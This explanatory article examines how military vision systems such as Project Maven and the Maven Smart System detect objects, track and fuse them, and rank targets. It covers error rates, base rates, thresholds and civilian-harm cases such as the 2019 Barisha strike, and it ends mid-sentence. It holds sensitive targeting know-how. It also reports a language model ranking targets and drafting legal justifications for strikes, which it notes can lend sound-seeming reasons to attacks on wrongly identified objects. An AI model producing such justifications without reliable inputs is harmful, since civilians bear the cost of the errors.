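# How battlefield vision systems that detect threats and recommend targets go wrong

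## How a vision system turns an image into a suggested target

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and labels objects of military interest, such as vehicles, people and weapons, in sensor data. It is usually called aided target recognition when a person decides on each find. Armed forces increasingly feed the results into decision-support systems, which give people information or recommendations but do not release weapons themselves. Together, the two systems take in camera images and present a suggested target to an analyst, an officer or a vehicle crew, who sometimes have only seconds to accept or refuse it.

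People have wanted to automate this work for about as long as aerial reconnaissance has existed. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) recalls that American photo interpreters tried computational methods during the Cold War, when satellite film was piling up faster than they could study it. The recognition programs of the 1980s and 1990s helped a little, but a change of weather, light or terrain could cause them to make errors. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large sets of labelled examples, made the present systems possible. Pierson, a former head of analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), considers the technology mature and blames institutions for its slow spread.

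### One truck, from camera to commander

Suppose a small drone is filming a country road near a front line, and a truck comes into view. (The truck and all its numbers are invented, and real systems may merge some of the stages or run them in another order.)

The camera turns the scene into a grid of pixels, perhaps thirty times a second. In a high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a distant truck may fill a patch 40 pixels wide and 20 high. That is 800 pixels, or about 0.04% of the picture. Haze, vibration and the compression needed to send video over a weak radio link all remove detail from that patch before any recognition software runs.

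The frame then goes to the detector, a neural network trained on pictures in which people had drawn boxes around objects and named them. The detector outputs a list of detections, each with a box, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The truck gets a box, the label "military truck" and a score of 0.81, which means an 81% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated. The labels come from a fixed list, so if the list has no entry for farm lorries, a farm lorry gets the nearest available label or none. A label describes what the object looks like, not who is driving it or what is under the tarpaulin. Pierson notes that an analyst can often make do with "tank" or "truck", whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian tank models, and the labelled images for such distinctions are hard to get and go out of date as an adversary modifies its equipment.

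Detectors produce many weak detections, so the system hides any that score below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the truck appears on the operator's screen with a box around it. A tractor behind a barn, which the detector also labelled "military truck" but scored at 0.34, gets no box. If the tractor had been a real army truck, the system would not have alerted the operator to it.

Each detection comes from a single frame. A tracker links detections across frames by using an object's past positions and speed to predict where it will appear next, then choosing the new detection that fits best. The result is a track, a running estimate of one object's identity, position and motion, such as "track 17, military truck, northbound at 40 kilometres an hour". When the truck passes under trees, the tracker carries the estimate forward for a few seconds without new detections, then attaches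 the track to whichever vehicle emerges near the predicted position, which is usually the same truck.

The next step is fusion, which combines the track with information from other sources. Suppose a radio intercept came from the same square kilometre ten minutes ago, and a report from the morning mentions truck-mounted rocket launchers in the district. The system now labels track 17 "possible launcher", even though the image has not changed. The new label is based on the assumption that the radio call, the report and the truck are related.

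Software then ranks the entry against others, using criteria such as the type of target or its distance from friendly troops. It also suggests a response, such as keeping the drone on the target, sending a second sensor, or assigning a weapon within range. Track 17 is third on a list of nine, with the name of an artillery unit beside it.

Finally, a person can accept the suggestion, refuse it or ask for another look. Suppose the truck belongs to a farmer who bought it from army surplus. The detector mislabeled it, the tracker has kept the wrong label attached for two minutes, and fusion has linked a radio call to it. The operator has to notice the detector's mistake from a display that mostly shows the results of the last steps.

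### How testers count hits and misses

Engineers test a detector on footage in which people have already marked the right answers. For that they need a rule for when a predicted box counts as having found a marked object, and the usual rule is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the two boxes overlap}}{\text{total area the two boxes cover}}$$

If the truck's true box is 40 by 20 pixels, a predicted box of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far to the right shares 600 pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 1,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. Many tests count an IoU of 0.5 or more as a correct detection. If the predicted box were 20 pixels off, the IoU would be 400 over 1,200, or 0.33, and those tests would count two errors. The box would be a false positive (an alert with no target of the stated kind there), and the truck would be a false negative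 (a target that raised no alert).

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds. Both depend on the threshold. In an example test clip with four army trucks, the detector outputs five detections. The table lists them from highest to lowest score, and each row gives the precision and recall with the threshold set just below that score.

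| Score | Real truck? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.90 | yes | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 0.70 | no | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 0.60 | yes | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.40 | no | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

With the threshold at 0.8, every alert is correct, but the detector misses two of the four trucks. At 0.5, it finds a third truck but also raises one false alarm. No threshold would find the fourth truck, because the detector never put a box on it.

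Average precision (AP) condenses the whole table into one number. In its simplest version, the tester takes the precision at each row where a real truck appears, enters zero for any truck the detector never found, and averages over all the real trucks: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Some test suites smooth the figures first, which changes the result slightly. Most also average AP over all object classes, which gives mean average precision (mAP). AP is a fair way to compare two detectors on the same footage, but it is much less useful to a crew, which works at one threshold and never sees the rest of the table. A false alarm over a boulder also lowers AP as much as one over an ambulance.

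### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven, the best-known American programme in this field, started with little more than the detector. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017 because drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who became its founding director, had come up with the idea of using AI on drone footage. According to Lawfare, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, liked the idea and asked for a demonstration. The Pentagon had begun to take object recognition seriously after a narrow academic test in 2015 in which computers labelled objects better than people did, according to Military.com's *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets*. John Shanahan, the Air Force general who spoke for the project, said in 2017 that the software would find the stretches of video that showed activity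 and label what was there. Teams of three analysts were doing that by hand, and would have more time to confirm finds. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir joined soon after.

"Maven" is still the name of the programme, which includes the target-recognition models. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes it from the Maven Smart System (MSS), a platform that draws on those models and much else, with Palantir as its main software integrator. MSS brings the feeds together on one map, and the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Yellow boxes mark potential targets in live video, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core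 military system* (2026). In the same program, a user can pick a detected target, compare the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Large language models let users ask questions about the data in plain English. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, says that in March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that MSS become a program of record, with stable long-term funding, and moved its oversight from the NGA to the Pentagon's AI office. The change was due by the end of September, but it is unclear whether it has taken full effect. A Pentagon official told a conference that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps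 makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened MSS to all its units, including reserves, in October.

### What is left for the person to decide

Maven in 2017 and MSS today use similar detectors for different purposes. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, so they treat intelligence processing, target nomination and "last mile targeting" separately. Grouping the uses by what the human decides, and when, gives much the same division.

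Some systems only raise alerts. The software draws a labeled box around an object on the screen, and an analyst, or the crew of a vehicle or drone, decides whether the label is correct. An analyst's role may end with reporting the confirmed find, as in the original Maven, and other people consider later whether to attack anything. In a crew under threat, the same two or three people have to decide both what the object is and whether to fire on it, possibly within seconds of the box appearing.

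A decision-support system that nominates targets leaves a person less to work out from scratch. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes targeting as a process with several steps, including identifying, tracking, vetting and approving targets, and software can now contribute to each. A person decides after the machine has selected and ranked the candidates and before any weapon fires. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that when the Army uses MSS, a person's approval automatically sends target data and fire orders to the artillery.

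How much thought goes into each approval depends largely on the number of recommendations. The NGA's director said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, Tom's Hardware reports. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has used a cell of about 20 people to do targeting work that took about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. No one has said that those 20 people handle 1,000 recommendations an hour, but if they did, and did nothing else, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. CSIS holds that MSS speeds up targeting without losing rigour. But its evidence concerns output and staffing, and a cell could match the old one on both while making more mistakes.

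The order is reversed for a drone that keeps following an object its pilot has marked. The pilot looks at the video, chooses a vehicle and marks it. The software then has to find that vehicle in each new frame and steer towards it, even after the radio link has dropped. It doesn't need to classify the vehicle, because the pilot has already judged what it is. That judgement may be sound, but once the link is gone the pilot can't correct the tracker or call off the attack.

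In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish these uses from autonomous weapons. They define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, identifies, selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. People make a general decision beforehand, such as which types of target are allowed, and the weapon applies it to a particular object. With a decision-support system, a person makes that particular decision. Autonomous weapons are used during the attack itself, while decision support is also used to draw up target lists beforehand and assess damage afterwards.

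An autonomous weapon that mistook the farmer's truck for a military truck on its target list would attack it unless something stopped the weapon, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system would cause harm only if a person believed the label and acted on it. The safeguards for autonomous weapons are therefore mostly limits set in advance on target types, area and duration, along with some way to switch the weapon off. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun argue that what matters is whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

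Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Blanchard and Bruun worry that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, can turn the human into a passive approver. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary even of the word "support", since some of these systems seem to diminish the part people play. These positions can all be right, because a person may formally approve every target without having the time or information to notice that one is a farmer's truck.

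The same machine can also fall into either class, depending on how it is used. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without waiting for the operator's decision. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the classification depends as much on how a force configures and commands a system as on what the system is. The drone with a marked target is hard to classify for another reason. As long as it stays on the vehicle that the pilot chose, a human has decided to strike that particular target, and by SIPRI's definition the drone isn't an autonomous weapon. But if the link drops and the tracker slips from the marked truck to an ambulance driving behind it, the drone will strike something that nobody selected, and nobody will be able to stop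 it.

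## False alarms, missed targets and where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold above 0.81 would have kept the farmer's truck off the operator's screen, but it would also have hidden every army truck that scored below the new threshold. If an army truck half under a tree scores 0.45, any threshold low enough to show it would also show the farmer's truck.

Lowering the threshold can only add alerts, since every detection that passed the old setting also passes the new one. Some of the extra alerts are real targets and some aren't, so recall and false alarms tend to rise together. Recall could rise without more false alarms at every setting only if all real targets scored higher than everything else in view. When objects are small and blurred, some farm lorries score higher than some army trucks. Better cameras and training data can reduce both missed targets and false alarms by making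 these scores overlap less, while moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

Most of what the public knows about Maven's errors comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the programme in 2026. When special operations forces first tried the software in Somalia, in late 2017, it was "picking up everything", she told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, and the analysts soon stopped using it. It labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that a contractor then helped the operators get more out of the software, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Yet during a live raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.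 A detector that is wrong most of the time can still be worth having if what it finds matters enough. It is hard to tell whether this one was, because the account of the raid doesn't include the number of false detections.

### Why most alerts can be wrong when targets are rare

The share of alerts that are wrong depends on both the detector and how rare the targets are. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects in a day's footage, such as parked cars, sheds and boulders, and 20 of them are military vehicles. The base rate, the share of objects that are targets, is then 0.2%. Suppose also that the detector raises an alert on 90% of the targets (its recall) and on 1% of the other objects (its false-positive rate).

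It finds 18 of the 20 vehicles. It also raises an alert on 1% of the other 9,980 objects, which makes about 100 false alerts. Only 18 of the 118 alerts are correct, so precision is about 15%. For any recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

A detector that errs on only 1% of harmless objects can still be wrong in most of its alerts, because harmless objects far outnumber targets. If there are 499 harmless objects for every target and the detector catches 90% of targets, then 5,000 objects will produce, on average, about 50 false alarms and 9 correct alerts.

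Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% without losing recall would take a better detector. It would leave about 10 false alerts beside the 18 true ones and raise precision to about 64%. An operator can get the same drop in false alarms by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more targets, as the table shows. The first three rows show one detector at three settings, and all the recall and false-positive rates are invented.

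| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95% | 5% | 19 | 499 | 4% |
| Middle threshold | 90% | 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| High threshold | 60% | 0.1% | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Better detector | 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 64% |

The base rate also explains how a detector can do well in trials and badly on patrol without any change in the software. Suppose testers park enough military vehicles on a range that one object in five is a target. At the same middle threshold, the detector gives 1,800 true alerts and 80 false ones per 10,000 objects, for a precision of about 96%, compared with 15% when targets were rare.

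Outside a worked example, the candidates are hard to count, because a detector considers a huge number of possible boxes in every image. False alarms per square kilometre, or per hour of video, give users a better idea of what to expect. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, searching a 10-by-10-kilometre area would give analysts 1,000 false detections to clear. The review doesn't give the number of correct detections, but precision can only have been high if the area was packed with real targets.

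A common way to deal with this is to split the search into stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic design for synthetic aperture radar, which produces images in nearly any weather. A quick first pass throws out background that obviously holds no target, a closer second pass separates real targets from natural clutter, and a final stage identifies each target. The first pass can use a low threshold, since a false alarm there only adds some computing time. But later stages can't recover a target that an earlier one threw out. If two stages each keep 95% of the targets they receive, about 90% survive both.

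### Which error costs more

Choosing a threshold means deciding how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Let $p$ be the probability that a detection is a real target, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. If the system raises an alert, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$. If it stays silent, the expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Alerting is the cheaper choice when

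$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

and solving for $p$ gives the rule:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. Using the rule therefore doesn't require putting a value on a life, but someone has to decide how many misses are as bad as one false alarm. The threshold is 0.9 if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A crew that leaves the threshold at 0.5 is treating the two errors as equally bad, even if nobody intended that.

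Suppose a system detects what has a 30% chance of being a missile team behind a wall. If a vehicle crew is driving towards the wall, a false warning will distract them for a few seconds and perhaps make them swerve, but a missed team may get them killed. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the crew should be warned of anything with more than a 10% chance of being a threat, so they should get this warning. If the same detection goes to a targeting cell many kilometres away, a false alarm may lead to a strike on a family, while a missed team may turn up again an hour later. If a false alarm there is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 90%, and the system shouldn't nominate the target. The two groups therefore need different thresholds, even if they use the same detector.

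The two cases are harder to separate when the people who get the warning can also shoot. A ship's crew under air attack has to avoid both errors within the same few seconds. The Naval Postgraduate School report *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) has two failure trees for ship self-defence, one for an incoming hostile attack and one for an attack on non-hostiles. A low threshold makes sense for telling the crew to look but is a poor guide to when they should fire, and a display that uses one alert for both purposes makes it easy to confuse the two.

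A 2019 strike in Syria shows the harm a wrong nomination can do. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes the American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. About 300 metres away, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. A tester would have scored the detection as correct, because there was a vehicle there.

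The harm an error does also depends on the setting. Military officials have argued to Manson that they could accept more errors at sea than on land. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she gives the example of a stretch of ocean that commercial ships have had time to leave once a war has begun, so that the force treats everything still inside as hostile. An algorithm that can detect a ship but not identify it might then be good enough to use. She told Hendrix that a weapon that misses at sea hits water, while one that misses in a city hits civilians. The argument rests partly on this difference in harm and partly on the base rate, because a larger share of the objects in a cleared area really are enemy ships. Both parts depend on the area being clear. If a fishing boat never heard the warning, or a friendly vessel has strayed in, a false alarm could do as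 much harm as it would anywhere else.

The cost rule works only if $p$ is a real probability, and a confidence score is one only if the model is calibrated. Suppose a force sets the threshold at 0.9 because it considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss, but detections that score 0.9 are right only 60% of the time. Counting a miss as 1, each alert at that score has an expected cost of 0.4 × 9, or 3.6, while not alerting has an expected cost of 0.6. Alerting is therefore six times worse, even though the force applied the rule correctly.

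Even a well-calibrated score can stop matching the true probability when the base rate changes. On the test range, where one object in five was a target, the odds that an object was a target were 1 to 4. A calibrated score of 0.9 raises those odds to 9 to 1, a 36-fold increase. On patrol the odds start at 1 to 499. If targets and harmless objects look just as they did on the range, the same score raises the odds to 36 to 499, a probability of about 7%. With the threshold that was right for the range, nearly all alerts on patrol would be false.

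The rule also weighs the consequences of each alert separately, although operators who get many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones. A false alarm can therefore do more harm when it follows many others in the same shift.

### Confirming a detection over several frames

With video, the system can also cut false alarms by waiting to see whether a detection lasts. Manson told Hendrix that the early Maven software assessed each frame separately, so the boxes flickered on and off when the detector found an object in one frame and lost it in the next, which distracted the analysts.

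A simple remedy is to raise an alert only when the detector finds the object in at least three of five frames. Suppose it mistakes a rock for a vehicle in 1% of frames, and each frame is an independent chance to make the mistake. The probability of three or more mistakes in five frames is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.01)^3(0.99)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.01)^4(0.99) + (0.01)^5 \approx 0.00001$$

or about 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from the first term: there are ten ways to choose three frames out of five, and the chance of a mistake in any particular three is one in a million. Real targets gain as well. A vehicle that the detector finds in 90% of frames, again independently, passes the test about 99% of the time.

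Even at one chance in 100,000, false alarms add up because video has so many frames. At thirty frames a second, a camera pointed at the same rock for an hour records 108,000 of them. If the system applies the rule continuously to the latest five frames, it will still raise a false alarm over that rock every hour or two. Without the rule, the system would draw a box around the rock about 1,080 times an hour, so the rule helps a great deal, but a scene may contain hundreds of rocks.

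The bigger weakness is the assumption that the errors are independent. Frames recorded a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture. If a rock has the outline and shadow of a truck in one frame, it probably has them in the next four, and the detector will make the same mistake each time. In the extreme case, the 1% false-positive rate means that one rock in a hundred looks like a vehicle in every frame, while the other 99 never do. Three-of-five confirmation then removes none of the false alerts, and the 10,000 objects in the earlier example still produce about 100.

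Real footage will usually contain both kinds of error. If four-fifths of the false detections are momentary glitches and one-fifth come from objects that always look like vehicles, confirmation removes almost all the glitches and leaves about 20 false alerts, roughly one for every true alert. Requiring detection in four frames out of five, or forty out of fifty, would hardly reduce that number, because a rock that always looks like a truck would still pass.

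A different view of that rock helps. The drone can fly round and see it from another side, or the system can check a thermal camera for the heat of an engine. Both take time. Five consecutive frames take a sixth of a second, but five views from different angles may take a minute, which a targeting cell can often spare and a crew under fire usually can't.

Confirmation also makes hard-to-see targets easier to miss. If the detector finds a half-hidden vehicle in only 40% of frames, the vehicle has about a 32% chance of passing a three-of-five test. An operator watching the unfiltered video would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one box in those five frames. Compared with a single frame, the rule raises the chance of detecting targets that the detector finds in more than half of frames and lowers it for those found in fewer than half. A crew that fears a miss more than a false alarm might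 require only two frames out of five, which raises the hidden vehicle's chance to about 66%. That also raises the false-alarm probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, even if errors are independent between frames.

### What Maven's accuracy figures leave out

In 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon data on Maven's accuracy. According to Military Times' account of the data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

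It is hard to know what these percentages measure. Strictly, accuracy is the share of all objects that a system judges correctly, which is a nearly useless measure when targets are rare. With 20 targets among 10,000 objects, a program that never raises an alert judges 9,980 of them correctly, so its accuracy is 99.8%. The detector that found 18 of the 20 targets has an accuracy of only 99.0%, because it raised 100 false alarms.

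The Pentagon's 60% almost certainly measures something else, perhaps the share of real objects that Maven found and named correctly. If so, Maven missed or misnamed four in ten, and the figure leaves out false alarms. Or it may be the share of Maven's labels that were correct, in which case four in ten labels were wrong and the figure leaves out objects Maven never labeled. The first reading would be more alarming for a crew worried about an ambush, and the second for a cell choosing what to strike.

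Military Times cites the Pentagon's numbers to support a remark by Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. He said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. His figure describes recall, and Maven's 60% may measure something else. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, so low recall mostly means that the operator has to find more targets unaided.

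An overall figure also depends on the mix of footage in the test. If a detector scores 70% on clear days and 30% in bad weather, testers who take three-quarters of their footage from clear days will report 60%, while those who take half will report 50%. Sources don't fully agree on which conditions brought Maven below 30%. *‘We want to use it for everything’*, a news article on the programme, connects the drop to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

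Manson told The Wire China that Maven's testers struggled to say whether the algorithms were better or worse than humans, partly because they had no human baseline. Someone evidently measured one later, since there is now a figure of 84%, but it means little unless we know whether the analysts saw the same images as the software and how long they had. The testers also objected that algorithms and people did different jobs, because an algorithm could search far more territory than any person and pass what it found to people for checking.

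Software that scores lower than analysts can still find more targets if it examines more imagery. If the analysts' 84% and the software's 60% both measure recall, the share of targets found in the imagery examined, then analysts with time for only a tenth of the imagery will find about 8 of every 100 targets, while software that examines all of it will find 60. Speed can matter as much as coverage. *Point, click, destroy* recounts how an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike, and how Maven, in a later test on the same video, detected him in less than a second. But people can check the software's detections only if there aren't too many false alarms among them, and the 60% figure doesn't show how many there were.

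Accounts of Maven from 2026 give no newer overall figure. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has by all accounts improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy rate. Manson is less positive about the effort to recognise Chinese ships. She told The Wire China that the Pentagon has collected an enormous amount of data for it, but that accuracy still isn't where anyone would want it to be.

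Officials have been more willing to publish the number of strikes. Terrill reports that officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign, or about one every three minutes. Even if 99% of the targets were correct, at least 20 would have been wrong. Analysts are supposed to review the software's labels, so the strikes should have a lower error rate than the raw detections, but how much lower depends on what the analysts could see and how long they had to look.

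## From a recognised object to a threat and a recommended response

An analyst who confirms that a detector's box contains a truck still doesn't know whose truck it is. Detectors learn classes such as "vehicle", "person" or "person with object" because annotators can see these in a picture and agree on how to label them. An object's status as hostile, friendly or civilian depends on what someone is doing and for which side, and on what the law of armed conflict allows in the circumstances.

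When a system detects a "person with object", the object may be a rifle, a shovel or a length of pipe, which can all appear as the same six dark pixels at a distance. A better camera can identify the object, but it can't show whether a man with a rifle is an enemy soldier, an allied militiaman, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep. Whether someone may lawfully be attacked can also change within a minute. The law forbids attacking a soldier who has surrendered, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A truck can be a lawful target if it is carrying ammunition to the front but not if it is carrying flour to a village shop, and the two loads look identical under a tarpaulin.

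A developer could add a class called "hostile vehicle", but annotators would have to label the training examples using either information from outside the picture or the decisions that forces made at the time. A detector trained on those decisions would learn to repeat them, including the wrong ones. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires forces to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt, and an ordinary detector has no equivalent of this rule.

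### What troops inferred from a moving van at Barisha

In Shabibi's account of the 2019 strike near al-Baghdadi's compound, Maven only detected the vehicle, and people had to decide what it was doing there. NPR sued for the military's 2020 review of the strike, and its *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the decision from that review.

At 11:26 p.m., troops saw a van approach an intersection where American forces had engaged combatants moments before. It turned onto the road to the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road some 15 metres in front of the van. The van kept going, and US forces struck it. The operation's commander later said that it had "displayed hostile intent". Barakat, the survivor, said that this was the shortest way to his village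 and that the men had seen no warning. NPR calculated that, even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

Driving on is evidence of hostility only if hostile drivers are more likely to do it than innocent ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{drove on})}{P(\text{civilian}\mid\text{drove on})}=\frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{civilian})}\times\frac{P(\text{drove on}\mid\text{hostile})}{P(\text{drove on}\mid\text{civilian})}$$

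Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that one van in five on such a road is hostile, so the odds start at 1 to 4. If drivers get half a minute of clear warning, perhaps 90% of hostile drivers and 10% of civilians drive on. The odds that a van that drives on is hostile are then 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. If drivers get two seconds, perhaps 95% of hostile drivers and 90% of civilians drive on, because there is too little time to stop. The probability then rises only from 20% to about 21%. In both cases, the troops would see a van drive on after warning shots.

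The judgement that the van was hostile also affected how people interpreted later events. A pilot took an explosion after the first hit as a sign that the van carried weapons, but the later review couldn't establish what had exploded. When the men ran from the van, US forces fired at them again. According to early reports, someone in the van had shot at helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that this had not happened.

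US Central Command, which ran the operation, called the allegations that the strike hit civilians "not credible" and said the men were combatants who had ignored warnings. According to NPR, the investigators apparently never contacted Barakat, and the Pentagon gave no evidence of the men's status beyond the troops' split-second assessment. An analyst summary had recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command found no record that anyone had written one. An advocacy group, the Zomia Center, has receipts showing that Barakat was taking olives to a press in the days before the strike. The receipts don't prove what the van was doing that night, but the military has published less evidence for its account.

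Maven's part in the strike is less certain than the deaths. Its role became public only in Manson's 2026 book, on which Shabibi relies. According to NPR's account of the military review, which doesn't mention Maven, troops watched the van themselves. Both accounts may be true, since the software could have drawn attention to a van that people then watched. If so, those people had about a minute to judge the van's status.

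Even the military may not know what part its software played in a strike. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) examines a strike in Iraq in February 2024 that hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing metres away. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that computer vision helped find targets for that night's more than 85 strikes. A spokesperson first told the investigators that there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the officer had described. Without a record of what the software did in each strike, nobody can trace a mistake back to the stage where it began.

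### What the system adds to a detection

Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that Maven's display is like a Google Earth for war, with white dots that each give an elevation, a coordinate, what is there, and whether it is friend or foe. A detector can identify the object, but the other details have to come from other data, and each can mislead in a different way.

| Added information | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
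|---|---|---|
| Location | A truck beside enemy guns is more likely to be military | The position is wrong, or civilians use the same road |
| Movement | A vehicle driving towards troops may be attacking | The only road home leads past the troops |
| Distance to friendly forces | A nearby threat leaves less time | Harmless vehicles nearby look urgent too |
| Known friendly positions | The system can mark friendly vehicles | A friendly vehicle with a broken beacon has no mark |
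| Protected sites | The system can warn of schools and hospitals | The site is missing from the database |

The problem in the last row has already occurred. The US target database still listed a school in the Iranian city of Minab as a naval facility when a missile hit the school in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Some systems use fixed rules to combine this information. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation platform, which the company claims can send a notification whenever the data meet conditions that users have set. One such condition might be any vehicle that comes within 500 metres of troops after dark. Whoever writes that rule judges the vehicle's status in advance, without seeing it. Both the van at Barisha and any neighbour driving home late would have met the condition.

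### How a wrong entry gets to the top of the list

With the context added, the system ranks the candidates. Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate this in *AI Decision Support Systems* with a target list in which each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians and buildings. In their example, an analyst picks an entry and asks for strike options, and the system pairs available aircraft or other platforms with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only what is already in the area. The only munition available there has a larger blast radius, so the officers have to weigh the target's escape against a greater risk to civilians. That decision is hard, but it assumes that the system has identified the target correctly.

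Language models now do part of this work. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. If a target's entry is wrong, a justification based on it can be well reasoned and still support an attack on the wrong object.

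Real ranking formulas are mostly secret, but a simple one multiplies the probability that an entry is right by the value of the target:

$$\text{priority} = P(\text{entry is right}) \times \text{value of the target}$$

Suppose priority is value multiplied by probability, and a rocket launcher has a value of 10 and an ordinary army truck 2. The farmer's truck, which fusion relabelled "possible launcher" with a probability of 0.4, gets a priority of 4. A real army truck, identified with a probability of 0.9, gets 1.8. The farmer's truck ranks higher because the system made the more serious mistake of labelling it a possible launcher. If fusion had left it labelled as an army truck, with a score of 0.81, its priority would have been 1.62, below the real army truck's.

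Launchers are rare, so the base rate matters here too. Suppose a district has 200 harmless trucks and two launchers, and fusion links reports of launchers to both launchers but also to 2% of the harmless trucks. The list then has six supposed launchers at the top, and four of them are harmless trucks. Ranking by importance therefore puts the most consequential errors where the operator looks first. The ranking is also only relative, so some entry will be first even if every entry is a mistake.

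Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that if developers reward a ranking system for choosing targets that analysts confirm, it may learn to favour those that are easy to confirm over those that matter.

### How errors add up, and what happens when they share a cause

Before anyone asks about status, several things have to be right about the entry. Suppose the detector's label is right 90% of the time, the tracker keeps it on the right vehicle 90% of the time, fusion links the right reports 80% of the time, and the position is close enough 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

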